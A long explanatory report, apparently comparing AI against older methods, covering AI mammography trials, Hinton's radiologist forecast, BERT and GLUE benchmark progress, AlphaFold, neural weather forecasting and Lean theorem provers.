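The best evidence about patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. According to Lund University, the AI software marked suspicious findings and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram.

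ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier results showing 44 percent less reading work and 29 percent more cancers detected with AI. But finding more cancers does not establish a benefit, because some may grow too slowly to cause harm. For the final report, Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) therefore counted *interval cancers*, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, and epocrates reports a specificity of 98.5 percent in both groups.

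ecancer describes the result as a 12 percent reduction in later diagnoses. That is stronger than the numbers allow. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial set out to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, and it succeeded, with much less work for radiologists.

The sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. Only about 11 of the 76 extra cancers correspond to a reduction in interval cancers. Most of the others would probably have been found at a later screening, or perhaps never. Researchers will need longer follow-up to learn how many of the women benefited from an earlier diagnosis.

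The British trial allows an indirect comparison between the new software and older CAD, which MASAI did not test. In the British trial, one reader with CAD found about as many cancers as two readers without it, but called back more women. In MASAI, a mostly single-reader system with deep learning found 29 percent more cancers than two readers without software, with the same specificity. The trials used the software differently, and MASAI still assigned two readers to the highest-risk mammograms. Even so, deep learning seems to have improved on CAD in actual screening, not just on test images.

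The German study PRAIM supports the same conclusion, but its design was weaker. It included 463,094 women screened at 12 sites from 2021 to 2023, and radiologists chose whether to use the AI software. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and they called back slightly fewer women when they used it. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups but could not rule out that radiologists had used AI on different kinds of cases. The study also had no results for interval cancers.

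In December 2026, researchers reported using AI to select women for additional MRI scans, which CAD's designers had not attempted. The ScreenTrustMRI trial, described in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026), concerned women whose mammograms looked clear but whom AI rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had the additional scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. The MRI found the cancers, so the result supports using AI to decide who should have one.

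Health services are still testing the technology in large trials. England began a £10 million trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Kooi and colleagues had first published their comparison with CAD more than ten years earlier. Part of that delay is inherent in screening research, because at MASAI's rates even 50,000 women in a group produce fewer than 100 interval cancers, and researchers must wait two years to count them. Older CAD had spread through American clinics in about a decade, with far weaker evidence of benefit.

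### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though the fuller quotation in The New Republic shows he allowed that it could take ten.

The ten years in Hinton's prediction have passed, and demand for radiologists is strong. Following his advice to stop training them would have worsened a shortage. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that American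 employment in radiology will grow by 5 percent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the talk, separates Hinton's advice from the prediction behind it. Gans takes the prediction to be that AI would make diagnoses without human intervention, a question within Hinton's expertise, unlike how many radiologists a country should train. Employment figures cannot test that prediction, because an ageing population needs more scans regardless of what software can do. On narrow tasks, such as grading retinal photographs, networks matched or beat specialists within Hinton's five years. But in the MASAI trial at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and radiologists also read many other kinds of scan and have many duties besides reading scans.

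Labor savings in daily work have been uneven. At the Mayo Clinic, a tool that the radiologist Theodora Potretzke helped develop saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). Another radiologist, Andrew Moriarity, told Issue Number One (2026) that early self-driving cars needed twice as many people as ordinary ones, and that AI in health care is still much closer to that stage.

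## Pretrained transformers in language understanding

Vision researchers were fine-tuning pretrained networks for new tasks by the end of 2013. The practice became common in language research only in 2018. Within about a year and a half, general pretrained models overtook specialised systems and passed the estimated human score on a leading test of language understanding.

### Separate designs for separate tasks

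In 2017, researchers usually designed a different neural network for each language task. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) describes several leading designs, many of which used recurrent networks. Recurrent networks read a text word by word and update a running summary after each word.

- *Question answering* means finding the answer to a question in a passage. One design read both texts with recurrent layers, compared the words of each with the words of the other, and then compared the passage with itself.
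- *Inference* means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A recurrent layer read the two sentences, further layers matched up their words, and a second recurrent layer processed the result.
- *Coreference* means finding which phrases refer to the same person or thing. The network computed a summary of each stretch of words and ranked the earlier phrases it might refer back to.

Most of these designs started from word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from a large body of text so that similar words get similar lists. Each word had one fixed list, so "bank" had the same numbers in "river bank" and "bank loan". The layers above had to learn to distinguish the two meanings using the task's labelled examples.

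These systems already learned their weights from data, so they were not hand-built in the way The Many Faces of Go was. But specialists still designed the arrangement of the layers for each task, and pretrained models made most of that work unnecessary.

### How self-attention works

The transformer comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who designed it for machine translation. Its main component is self-attention, which recalculates each word's vector using the other words in the text. For every word, the layer multiplies the current vector by three grids of learned weights to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that word i gives to word j is:

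weight(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j) ÷ √d) ÷ sum over all words m of exp(q(i) · k(m) ÷ √d)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and d is the number of entries in a key. The new vector for word i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. For all words at once, the formula is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and softmax turns scores into weights that add up to 1. Dividing by √d prevents large scores from giving almost all the weight to one word, which would make training difficult.

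In this example, the three words are "river bank flooded", d = 4, and the query for "bank" is (2, 0, 1, 0). The first number in each value stands for water and the second for money.

| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 1, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (5, 0) |
| bank | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (2, 2) |
| flooded | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (4, 0) |

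The new vector for "bank" is about (4.2, 0.5). Its own value was split evenly between water and money, and "river" has moved it strongly towards water. In a real network, the numbers seldom have such simple meanings. The original transformer ran eight of these calculations in parallel in each layer, with 64 entries per key, and stacked several layers. Self-attention ignores word order, so the network also adds information about each word's position.

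A recurrent network has to process a text one word at a time, in order. Self-attention processes all the words of a training text at the same time, which suits graphics processors, and it connects distant words directly.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning on text

Vision networks had pretrained on photographs that people had labelled, but language models can pretrain on unlabelled text because the words they must predict are already in it. Some models read from left to right and predict each next word, while others predict words that the training program has hidden. If the hidden word in "the river ___ flooded" is "bank" and the model gives it a probability of 0.25, the error is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39.

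BERT, a transformer from Google, learned partly by predicting hidden words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) report in *BERT* that the training program picked 15 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) for the model to predict. It replaced 80 percent of these with a blank marker and 10 percent with a random token, and left the rest unchanged. The marker never appears in later tasks, so a model trained only on blanks would have been less prepared for ordinary text. BERT also learned to judge whether one passage followed another. Its training text was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia.

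Fine-tuning then needs very little new design. For an inference task, BERT processes two sentences together, and one added layer turns its summary vector into scores for whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the larger version of BERT, that vector has 1,024 entries, so the new layer adds 3,072 weights to the existing 340 million. For question answering, the added layer scores each word as a possible start or end of the answer. Training adjusts both the new weights and the pretrained ones. Devlin and colleagues could fine-tune BERT for any of their results in at most an hour on one of Google's AI processors, so other groups with the pretrained model could adopt the method without much computing power.

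### The records of 2018 and 2019

The main benchmark was *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which combines nine existing tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. The training sets range from 634 to 393,000 examples, and the small ones were meant to favor models that carry knowledge from one task to another. A model's GLUE score is its average across the tasks.

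In February 2018, Peters and colleagues introduced ELMo, a pretrained recurrent network that gave each word a vector that depended on the sentence. Researchers fed these vectors into their existing task-specific models. ELMo raised scores from 81.1 to 85.8 on question answering, from 67.2 to 70.4 on coreference, and from 88.0 to 88.7 on inference.

That June, OpenAI released GPT, a transformer pretrained to predict the next word and then fine-tuned for each task. BERT followed in October. XLNet, a rival pretrained transformer, appeared in 2019, as did RoBERTa, a retrained BERT (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019, *RoBERTa*). T5, the last model in the table, has up to 11 billion weights (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*). The two earliest scores and the human estimate of 87.1 come from *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun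 and colleagues, 2019).

| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Best baseline with only word vectors pretrained | 63.7 |
| April 2018 | Baseline using ELMo | 66.5 |
| June 2018 | GPT | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 |
| July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | 88.5 |
| October 2019 | T5 | 90.3 |

The table makes the arrival of pretrained transformers look more dramatic than it was, because its first two rows are baselines run by the GLUE team, not the best specialised system for each task. Devlin and colleagues made the fairer comparison on eight of the nine tasks. The best earlier systems averaged 74.0, and GPT averaged 75.1 but beat them on only four tasks, losing on the other four. BERT averaged 82.1 and won on all eight. GPT therefore marked the arrival of pretrained transformers, meaning their first competitive use, but BERT established the clear lead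 four months later.

GLUE has no results from before 2018, so BERT's jump on it can't be converted into years of earlier progress. A rough estimate is possible for SQuAD, a set of 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, which has a short history of earlier results. Its F1 score measures the overlap between the program's answer and the correct one. In November 2017, an ensemble of 11 ELMo-based models held the record with 87.4. About a year later, the best system without BERT had 91.7, already above the human score of 91.2, and BERT reached 93.2. The record had been rising by about 4.3 points a year, so BERT's extra 1.5 points equaled roughly four months of progress at that rate. BERT gained more on a harder version of the test, in which some questions have no answer. It scored 83.1, compared with 78.0 for the best earlier system and 89.5 for humans.

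GLUE's designers replaced it with SuperGLUE in May 2019. They chose eight tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but existing systems could not. Their best BERT-based system scored 71.5, against 89.8 for people, and they expected the gaps to be "challenging to close". T5 scored 88.9 that October, closing 95 percent of the gap in five months. It beat the human estimates on both reading-comprehension tasks but fell short of perfect human scores on two others.

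### SWAG, a test that lasted two months

Pretrained transformers caught up even faster on SWAG. *SWAG* (August 2018) introduced 113,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (2019) gives an example in which a woman sits down at a piano on stage. In the right continuation, she nervously places her fingers on the keys, and in a wrong one, she is in the crowd watching dancers.

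To make the test hard, its designers used adversarial filtering. They generated many wrong answers, tried a group of strong models on them, and kept the ones that these models could not easily detect. Random guessing gets 25 percent. Devlin and colleagues report the following results:

| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Inference network with fixed word vectors | 52.7 |
| The same network with ELMo | 59.2 |
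| GPT | 78.0 |
| BERT | 86.3 |
| One human expert | 85.0 |
| Five human annotators combined | 88.0 |

BERT matched the expert two months after the test appeared. The human scores come from only 100 questions, so they could easily be off by several points, but the test clearly left little room for improvement.

GPT was already available when SWAG came out, and it accounts for 69 percent of the accuracy gap between the ELMo system and BERT. Part of the apparent leap therefore happened because SWAG's designers had measured its difficulty with older models. Filtering against a set of models removes the clues those models can use, but a model that has learned more about what usually happens next can still do well.

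### What caused the jump

BERT differed from earlier systems in architecture, pretraining, size and computation. Three of the papers report experiments that varied one or two of these at a time. The rows below use different tests, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Change | Source | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain the model | Raffel and colleagues | GLUE | 66.2 | 83.3 |
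| Let the words of the input attend in both directions | Raffel and colleagues | GLUE | 74.7 | 81.8 |
| Predict hidden words, not the next word | Devlin and colleagues | SQuAD | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Increase 110 million weights to 340 million | Devlin and colleagues | GLUE, eight tasks | 79.6 | 82.1 |
| Improve the settings and train on three times as many sequences | Liu and colleagues | SQuAD, harder version | 81.8 | 87.3 |
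| Use ten times as much text | Liu and colleagues | SQuAD, harder version | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| Train five times as long | Liu and colleagues | SQuAD, harder version | 87.7 | 89.4 |

Pretraining made the biggest difference. Without it, the transformer in Raffel and colleagues' tests scored 66.2 on GLUE, hardly more than the older baseline's 63.7, although the two scores come from different parts of the data. Pretraining helped less on tasks with many labelled examples. On English-to-French translation, which has tens of millions, it raised the score only from 39.77 to 39.82.

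Predicting hidden words has an advantage over predicting the next word because the model can use context on both sides. The details of the training task mattered much less. Raffel and colleagues tried several ways of hiding words, and most changed the GLUE score by about a point or less. Liu and colleagues dropped BERT's second training task, judging whether one passage follows another, and did as well or slightly better. Devlin and colleagues had found this task important, but Liu and colleagues suspect that the earlier test removed the task and kept its paired passages.

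RoBERTa kept BERT's architecture and hidden-word objective, so its gains came from changes in training. On the harder version of SQuAD it gained 7.6 points over BERT, more than BERT's lead over earlier systems on that test. Liu and colleagues attribute the first 5.5 points, gained with the same training text as BERT, to better design choices. But that run used batches of 8,000 sequences for 100,000 steps, against BERT's 256 for a million, so it also processed about three times as many sequences. The results therefore don't show how much of the 5.5 points came from the settings and how much from the extra computation.

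Model size mattered more than the quantity of text. Raffel and colleagues pretrained a model on only about 8 million tokens, less text than a hundred novels, repeated 4,096 times. It scored 76.3 on GLUE, achieving 59 percent of the gain from pretraining on text that never repeated. T5 scored 77.4 with 60 million weights and 90.3 with 11 billion.

None of these papers trained a recurrent network of BERT's size on BERT's text, so it is uncertain how much the transformer itself contributed. ELMo's smaller gains are weak evidence that recurrent networks were worse, because ELMo also differed from BERT in keeping its pretrained weights fixed while the task-specific layers were trained. The transformer probably helped mostly by making large-scale pretraining practical.

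Language understanding partly fit this report's definition of a lagging domain. Text was plentiful, fine-tuning was routine in vision, and Andrew Dai and Quoc Le had pretrained and fine-tuned recurrent networks on text in 2015. But this approach might not have beaten the specialised systems without a large enough model. Devlin and colleagues tested a three-layer version of BERT that scored 77.9 on GLUE's largest inference task, below the best system before GPT, which scored about 80.6. A six-layer version scored 81.9. An earlier team with a much smaller model could reasonably have concluded that pretraining was not worth the effort.

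### Did the models exploit shortcuts?

A model can get a high benchmark score without solving the task in the intended way. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) notes that researchers came to treat GLUE as a general marker of progress in language understanding, although it is a particular collection of English tasks. If those tasks contain accidental clues, a model can score well by learning the clues.

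McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested three shortcuts a model might take in inference. It might assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, any unbroken sequence of its words, or any complete clause inside it. These rules often work. In GLUE's largest inference training set, 2,158 examples supported the first rule and only 261 contradicted it.

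The HANS test contains 30,000 examples built from sentence templates, and the shortcuts give the wrong answer in half of them. For instance, "the judge called the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer called the judge. BERT was almost always right when the shortcuts worked. On the other half, it scored far below the 50 percent expected from guessing and failed every example that swapped the subject and object.

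Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, tested BERT on a task where the model is given a claim and a reason and must choose which of two assumptions, called warrants, connects them. BERT's best run got 77 percent right. When they trained it on the warrants alone, which makes the task meaningless, its best run still got 71 percent. Clues in the reasons and claims accounted for the other six points, so they concluded that BERT's whole performance could have come from accidental patterns.

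The HANS result is strong evidence that this version of BERT, fine-tuned on that training set, did not reliably use sentence structure, but weaker evidence that BERT was unable to. McCoy and colleagues point out that the same model did well on tests of grammatical agreement, which require it to tell subjects from objects. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data also reduced the errors. The original training set had done little to make the model use its knowledge of sentence structure. On a different kind of question, Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, found that BERT did use relevant commonsense knowledge and was more accurate when that knowledge was present, though this correlation does not rule out shortcuts elsewhere.

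Shortcuts also do not explain BERT's lead over older systems. All three earlier designs that McCoy and colleagues tested failed in the same way. BERT was noticeably better than all three on two of the three shortcuts and slightly worse than one of them on the third. The objection makes a score of 87 on GLUE weaker evidence of understanding, for old and new systems alike, but BERT was still a real improvement over the older systems.

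Within months, language models went from chance level to nearly human level on Winograd schemas, questions written by hand to defeat simple statistical methods. Each asks what a pronoun refers to, and the answer depends on everyday knowledge. On SuperGLUE's version, BERT scored 64.3 percent, below the 65.1 percent for always giving the more common answer. Five months later, T5 scored 93.8 percent, while people scored 100. Part of that gain came from about 1,000 extra pronoun examples and a better way of posing the question, so it does not reflect the model alone. The BERT model that failed on HANS had 110 million weights, a hundredth as many as T5, so its failures are poor evidence about the much larger models of 2026.

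## Neural networks in protein structure, weather forecasting and theorem proving

Older systems for protein structure prediction, weather forecasting and theorem proving relied on chemistry, physics and logic, whereas older Go and vision programs relied largely on their designers' rules of thumb. A weather simulation solves equations that physicists have trusted for more than a century, so it was far from obvious that a network trained on past weather could forecast more accurately.

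### Folding proteins by hand-built energy functions

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a particular shape. Reading the sequence of a chain is cheap, but finding its shape in a laboratory can take months or years. A contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested prediction programs every two years since 1994, using proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Its main score, GDT, averages the percentages of residues that a program places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. For example, percentages of 30, 50, 70 and 90 give a score of 60.

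The hardest targets, called free-modelling targets, resemble no known structure that a program could copy. Rosetta, a leading hand-built program, handled them by fragment assembly:

1. For each short stretch of the chain, it looks up pieces of known proteins with similar sequences.
2. It inserts one of these pieces at random, which changes the shape of the whole chain.
3. It calculates an energy, a weighted sum of terms for such things as how tightly the atoms pack and whether oily residues sit on the inside.
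4. If the energy falls, it keeps the change. If the energy rises by ΔE, it keeps the change with probability exp(−ΔE ÷ T), where T is a setting that lets the chain escape from dead ends.
5. It repeats this many thousands of times from many starting points and picks among the low-energy results.

A protein chain can take far too many shapes to search thoroughly, and the energy function was only approximate, so even the best shape found could be wrong.

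According to AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), free modelling hardly improved for about ten years before 2012. Then researchers learned to use evolutionary data. If a positively charged residue touches a negatively charged one and a mutation makes the first negative, a second mutation that makes its partner positive can restore the attraction. The two positions therefore tend to change together across thousands of related proteins, and a program that detects this can infer that they are close. The method needs many related sequences, which most of the hard targets in 2014 lacked, so its power became clear only in the 2016 contest. By then, before DeepMind entered the field, Jinbo Xu's group was already using convolutional networks to clean up these predicted contacts.

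### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

DeepMind's AlphaFold kept the evolutionary data and changed what the network predicted. For each pair of residues, it gave a probability for every range of distances instead of a yes-or-no contact. The program turned these probabilities into an energy:

energy(d) = −ln(P(d) ÷ P₀(d))

P(d) is the network's probability for distance d, and P₀(d) is a reference probability that ignores the particular sequence. If the network gives a distance a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.1, the energy is −1.61, which pulls the pair towards that distance. A network probability of 0.05 with the same reference gives +0.69, which pushes the pair away. AlphaFold added a conventional physics-based term, then adjusted the chain by gradient descent to lower the total energy. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* describes three versions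 guided by these distances. DeepMind had also tried fragment assembly, and discovered only halfway through the contest that simple gradient descent was enough.

At the 2018 round of CASP, the biennial protein structure prediction contest, AlphaFold's median score on free-modelling targets was 58.9, against 52.5 for the runner-up. AlQuraishi, who competed that year, called the advance "two CASPs in one", or more exactly 1.8 times the average gain per contest since 2012. The extra 0.8 of a contest's gain put AlphaFold only 1.6 years ahead of the trend. But if the trend also includes the flat decade before 2012, the yearly rate falls to two sevenths of its recent value and the same result is over ten years ahead, which makes it a discontinuity. AlQuraishi also points out that academic groups made an advance of about the same absolute size in 2016, which drew few if any headlines.

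The larger step came in 2020, when AlphaFold 2 dropped the separate folding stage. Its network uses attention, as a transformer does, to pass information back and forth between the related sequences and a table of residue pairs, then outputs atom positions directly. Training can therefore adjust the whole network based on the error in the final shape. Its median score was 87.0 on the free-modelling targets and 92.4 on all targets. According to a notice reprinted in IUCr's *DeepMind and CASP14*, about two thirds of its predicted structures scored above 90, where the remaining differences are about as large as errors in the laboratory measurements.

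In 2018 AlQuraishi estimated that scores might reach about 85 in four years if the trend, now including AlphaFold, continued, but they got there in two. AlphaFold's 6.4-point lead in 2018 equaled between 0.8 and 1 contest's worth of progress at the older rate, so AlphaFold 2's further gain of 28 points equaled roughly four contests' worth. That is a jump of five to seven years beyond the two that had passed, although the estimate mixes medians with AlQuraishi's averages.

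AlphaFold 2 still depended heavily on evolutionary data. DeepMind found that its accuracy dropped substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences as input. The model learned how a family of proteins folds from evolutionary records rather than by simulating the physics of folding.

DeepMind did not enter in 2022, but most of the top groups built on AlphaFold 2. There was little left to gain on single chains, so researchers turned to complexes of several proteins. The main score for contacts between chains almost doubled from the previous contest.

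### Language models and protein design

Design is the reverse problem, where a researcher starts with a job, such as binding to a certain receptor, and needs a protein to do it. Specialised networks such as RFdiffusion have largely replaced fragment assembly here too. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose language models could design protein structures and sequences through reasoning and code.

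In the first laboratory test, 35 of 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs bound to their targets, or 10.9 percent. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this with the 19 percent in RFdiffusion's original paper, but the comparison is rough because the targets differed. Specialised models also supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's structures and screened the candidates. The Japanese site oaoage reports in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026) that 18 of the 35 successes involved a single target. When OpenAI's models redesigned the binding loops of existing antibody fragments, 70 percent of 182 designs bound, but those fragments already worked.

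In a computer test of building proteins around a required piece of structure, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The OpenAI models remain weak at CASP's task, predicting a whole structure from a sequence. If later models take the lead there, a general-purpose method will have overtaken a specialised network rather than a hand-built program. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, tested whether an AI agent could supply the expertise and labour needed to run the specialised tools, which is a more modest goal than replacing them.

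### Simulating the atmosphere

A conventional weather model begins with an estimate of the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in every cell of a global grid. It uses the equations for moving air and heat to calculate the values a few minutes later, then repeats this step until it has simulated several days. Clouds and other processes smaller than a cell need hand-written approximations. The leading global model, at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), had cells about nine kilometres wide. Better models, measurements and computers had extended useful forecasts by about a day per decade, so a five-day forecast was as good as a four-day forecast ten years earlier.

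DeepMind's GraphCast, which appeared in December 2022, contains none of the physical equations that conventional forecasting models solve. It takes the current state of the atmosphere and its state six hours earlier and predicts the state six hours ahead. Running it 40 times, with each prediction fed into the next run, gives a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one AI processor. GraphCast learned from 39 years of past weather, and its errors were lower than those of ECMWF's model on 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length.

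Accuracy improved quickly. In February 2022 Ryan Keisler, working alone, trained a similar network that came close to the conventional models at coarse resolution. Huawei's Pangu-Weather beat ECMWF's model that November, a month before GraphCast. ECMWF began running its own network, AIFS, operationally in February 2025, and in July it added a version that produces many alternative forecasts. ECMWF reported gains of up to 20 percent over its physical model on some measures.

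The jump was moderate. GraphCast reduced the error in a standard pressure measure by around 10 percent. The error in conventional forecasts of that measure roughly doubles between day three and day five, so a 10 percent reduction adds about a quarter of a day of forecast range. At a rate of one day of range gained per decade, that is less than three years of progress.

### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

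Forecasting networks trained to minimise squared error make hurricanes look too weak. If a storm is equally likely to end up in either of two places, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error shows a half-strength storm in both. This blurring barely worsens the average score.

DeepMind's later cyclone model avoids much of this by generating many separate forecasts. DeepMind trained it on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. Its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) equates this improvement to about a decade of progress. After subtracting the progress expected in the year or so since the previous best model, the jump falls just short of a discontinuity. The test used past storms from 2023 and 2024, and the baseline for wind strength was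 HWRF, a model that the US weather service had begun to replace in 2023.

Live forecasts give a better test. The US National Hurricane Center used AI models in its operations for the first time in 2025. It measures skill against a simple baseline that knows only past storms and a storm's recent movement:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The National Hurricane Center's official Atlantic forecasts of storm position had 72 percent skill at 48 hours, meaning that their error was 28 percent of the baseline's. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that DeepMind's model slightly outperformed these forecasts from 12 to 72 hours. *Google's new hurricane model was breathtakingly good this season* reports a larger gap with the main American global model, giving preliminary five-day errors of 165 nautical miles for DeepMind's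 model and 360 for the American one. But the American model was among the worst that season, and the European physical model came close to DeepMind's at four and five days.

The lead grew in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that through September 6, DeepMind's position forecasts were up to 30 percent better than the official ones at five days. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October, DeepMind's model correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first predicted a path towards Louisiana. The official forecast is a slightly imperfect benchmark because the forecasters could see DeepMind's output and also gave up some accuracy to avoid sudden changes between forecasts. Their access to DeepMind's output makes the network's advantage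 over older methods look smaller than it was.

In 2026, DeepMind's model only matched the official forecasts of wind strength, and a statistical blend of several models did best. ECMWF's network forecast wind strength very badly in 2025, with negative skill. Correcting its output afterwards cut the error by a factor of three in tests on that season's storms, so the problem was largely easy to fix.

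### Why weather networks still need physics

GraphCast was trained on 39 years of data from ERA5, a reconstruction that ECMWF made by running a physical model over past decades and continually correcting it with observations. No instrument has measured the whole atmosphere. Stations are dense in Europe and sparse over the oceans, and satellites measure radiation, from which temperature and humidity have to be inferred.

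Each new forecast also needs a starting state, and forecasting centres produce it in much the same way. For a single temperature, the correction is:

corrected value = model value + K × (observation − model value)

K is the variance of the model's error divided by the sum of the model's and the instrument's error variances. If the model gives 10°C with a variance of 1 and a thermometer reads 12°C with a variance of 3, K is 0.25 and the corrected value is 10.5°C. A real system combines millions of observations at once and uses the physical model to correct estimates for places without instruments.

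So GraphCast replaced the simulation of future weather but still relied on a physical model's estimates of past and present weather. This dependence is weakening, as Google's WeatherNext 3, released in September 2026, trains directly on station measurements and takes in live satellite images, which avoids some of the six-hour delay in data from physical models. But it still uses conventional estimates of the atmosphere's state alongside those images, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026).

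### Proof by saturation and by tactics

An older automatic theorem prover, such as E or Vampire, uses a method called saturation. It assumes the opposite of the statement it is trying to prove and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. Suppose it has the facts "every prime above 2 is odd" and "7 is a prime above 2", and must prove that 7 is odd. It adds the assumption "7 is not odd", then combines the two facts to get "7 is odd", which contradicts the assumption. On a real problem, every new consequence can combine with all the earlier ones, and their number soon becomes enormous. Specialists therefore wrote rules for choosing which formula to try next. Typically, the prover picks the shortest one, but every few steps it picks the oldest so that no formula is passed over forever.

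Such programs work best in restricted logical languages. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a related kind of solver that is predictable enough to run a billion times a day in Amazon's security controls but handles only simple logic. Interactive provers such as Lean can express almost any mathematics, but somebody has to supply the steps. Much of this work is done with tactics, small hand-written programs that each carry out a routine piece of reasoning.

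To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person writes the numbers as r + r and s + s and proposes r + s as half of the sum. A tactic then checks the algebra. Language models took over the creative part, which is the proposal. A model writes a step or a whole proof, and Lean accepts or rejects it. Researchers can train the model on the accepted proofs and repeat the cycle without anyone grading the answers.

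### The miniF2F record

The miniF2F benchmark, introduced in 2021, has a test set of 244 problems, mostly from school competitions and olympiads. The systems below come from OpenAI (GPT-f), Meta (HyperTree Proof Search), DeepSeek, and ByteDance (Seed-Prover). The first row shows a hand-written search through a fixed list of tactics.

| Date | System | Problems solved in Lean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Fixed list of tactics | 18.0 |
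| 2021 | GPT-f | 29.2 |
| May 2022 | HyperTree Proof Search | 41.0 |
| August 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 63.5 |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9 |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 99.6 |

Language models led on this test from the start but took four years to finish it. The record rose by about 11 points a year from GPT-f to August 2024, then by 36 points over the next year, which put it about two years ahead of the earlier trend.

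Measured by the logarithm of the failure rate, the same year is a jump of about 19 years, because failures fell from 36.5 percent to 0.4 percent. The last figure is fragile because it represents one problem out of 244. If the comparison stops at DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the jump is less than five years. The amount of computation allowed also differs between rows. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 82.4 percent of problems with 32 attempts per problem and 88.9 percent with 8,192.

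The acceleration had a source outside theorem proving. In late 2024 and early 2025, laboratories learned to train language models to reason at length before answering, mainly on ordinary mathematics and programming. Several groups then applied the same training method to Lean. This looks more like a catch-up than GPT-f's modest start does.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Competition problems have short proofs, but Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 129 pages and relied on many earlier results. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formal proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of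 the project. In the successful run, a researcher gave direction and the agents used Prove2Me, a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones.

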